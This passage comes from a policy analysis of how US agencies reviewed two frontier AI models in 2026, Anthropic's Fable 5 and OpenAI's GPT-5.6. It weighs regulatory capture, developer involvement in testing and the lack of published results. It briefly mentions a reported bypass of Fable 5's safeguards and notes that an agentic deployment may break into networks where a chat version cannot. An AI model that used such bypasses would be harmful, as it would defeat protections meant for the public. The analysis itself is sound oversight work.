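The framework leaves out open-weight models, and some of their developers told Nolan that they weren't sure whether they could submit a model anyway. The exemption could help them catch up with the leaders, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A hospital, for example, might choose a system that federal testers had examined over one that had never been eligible for testing.

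This could favour large companies even if no official intends it to. Anthropic and OpenAI can send engineers to Washington to ask what a vague term means, while a small laboratory has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it may not survive several weeks without its main product.

The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the framework can't protect the public "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook". Many tech companies, including smaller developers, don't know either. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the Frontier Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that outsiders can question its work. This would probably help small developers more than an invitation to the next private briefing, because they could read the rules before deciding what to build.

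### Why testers need the people who built the model

Despite these risks, companies' engineers are useful in reviews because government agencies have few specialists of their own and the people who built a model know things about it that others would take weeks to discover. CyberScoop reports that early in the Trump administration CAISI was already working informally with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

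Without the developer's engineers, testers may also test the wrong version of a model. The Just Security article on mandatory review explains that a model's behavior depends on how the developer has fine-tuned it, what instructions it receives and which other systems it can reach. For example, testers using a simple chat window might find that a model can't break into a network. Customers may get a version that can run programs and keep working for hours, and that version may succeed. An engineer from the company could point out this difference at the start.

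Wei and colleagues likewise regard some industry involvement as inevitable and desirable because regulators need technical knowledge. To limit companies' influence, they recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding and greater transparency. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* says the center has assembled scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity. That expertise should let the center challenge what companies tell it, although its small budget limits how often it can.

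The best arrangement is probably for the company to explain the system while the agency chooses the tests, runs them on computers it controls and writes the conclusion. Anthropic's offer of computing power complicates this, because a company that provides the computers may be able to see what testers are trying. The agency could instead ask for money or for capacity at a separate cloud provider.

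### Five checks applied to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Outsiders can't observe whether officials decided for good reasons, but they can see some signs of independence. The table applies five checks to the two reviews of June and July 2026.

| Check | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | What the public record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agency run its own tests? | Yes, according to Anthropic and several officials | Yes, CAISI ran further tests during the limited preview | The methods, and how much the companies helped |
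| Did it ever reject the company's evidence? | Yes, according to one official | Unclear, though OpenAI made "many changes" | Why the agencies rejected Anthropic's first repair, and who asked for OpenAI's changes |
| Did it publish the results? | No | No | Whether the results supported the restrictions |
| Did rivals face the same terms? | No, only Anthropic received an export order | No, OpenAI received a request | How the models scored against the government's own threshold |
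| Could the company appeal? | Only to the bureau that issued the order, with little chance in court | There was no formal decision to appeal | What officials would have done if OpenAI had refused |

Both reviews pass the check on testing, but only in a limited sense, because an agency can run its own tests and still use the company's methods or ask only the questions the company suggests. CAISI tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards, but it is not known whether its testers devised their own attacks or mainly repeated Amazon's. OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington during the tests of GPT-5.6. They may have only answered questions, or they may have influenced which results the testers took seriously.

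The rejection of Anthropic's first repair is the best public evidence against capture in either case. Anthropic thought the original problem was minor, so testers who had adopted its view would have accepted the repair. But officials who wanted to punish Anthropic would also have rejected it. The agencies' reasons would help show whether the rejection came from independent judgment or a wish to punish the company. If the repair had passed every technical test, politics would be a more plausible explanation.

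Publication is therefore the check that would most help outsiders judge whether a review meets the others, and neither review meets it at all. Even the export order became public only because Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The letter did not explain how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would help foreign military intelligence.

The comparison with rivals is harder to interpret. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government took no action against GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it. But officials had already said that models below Mythos's level did not pose the same threat.

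GPT-5.6 is a better comparison because officials reportedly thought it was about as capable as Mythos. They treated Anthropic much more harshly than OpenAI, but Fable 5 was already on sale and had a reported bypass. There was also no earlier case to compare with. Egan (2026), who has been a legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Releasing the companies' scores on the same tests would let the government show that it had treated them alike.

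Neither company had a good way to appeal. Anthropic did not sue over the export order, but a company called Legion Legaltech challenged it in federal court in Washington on June 23, arguing among other things that a model's answers are "informational materials" that the government can't restrict. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

OpenAI had even less to challenge. It had agreed to let the administration screen the new model's users (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*), so a judge had no order to review. A developer in the same position could at least ask the administration to put its request and reasons in writing, so that a court or congressional committee could examine them.
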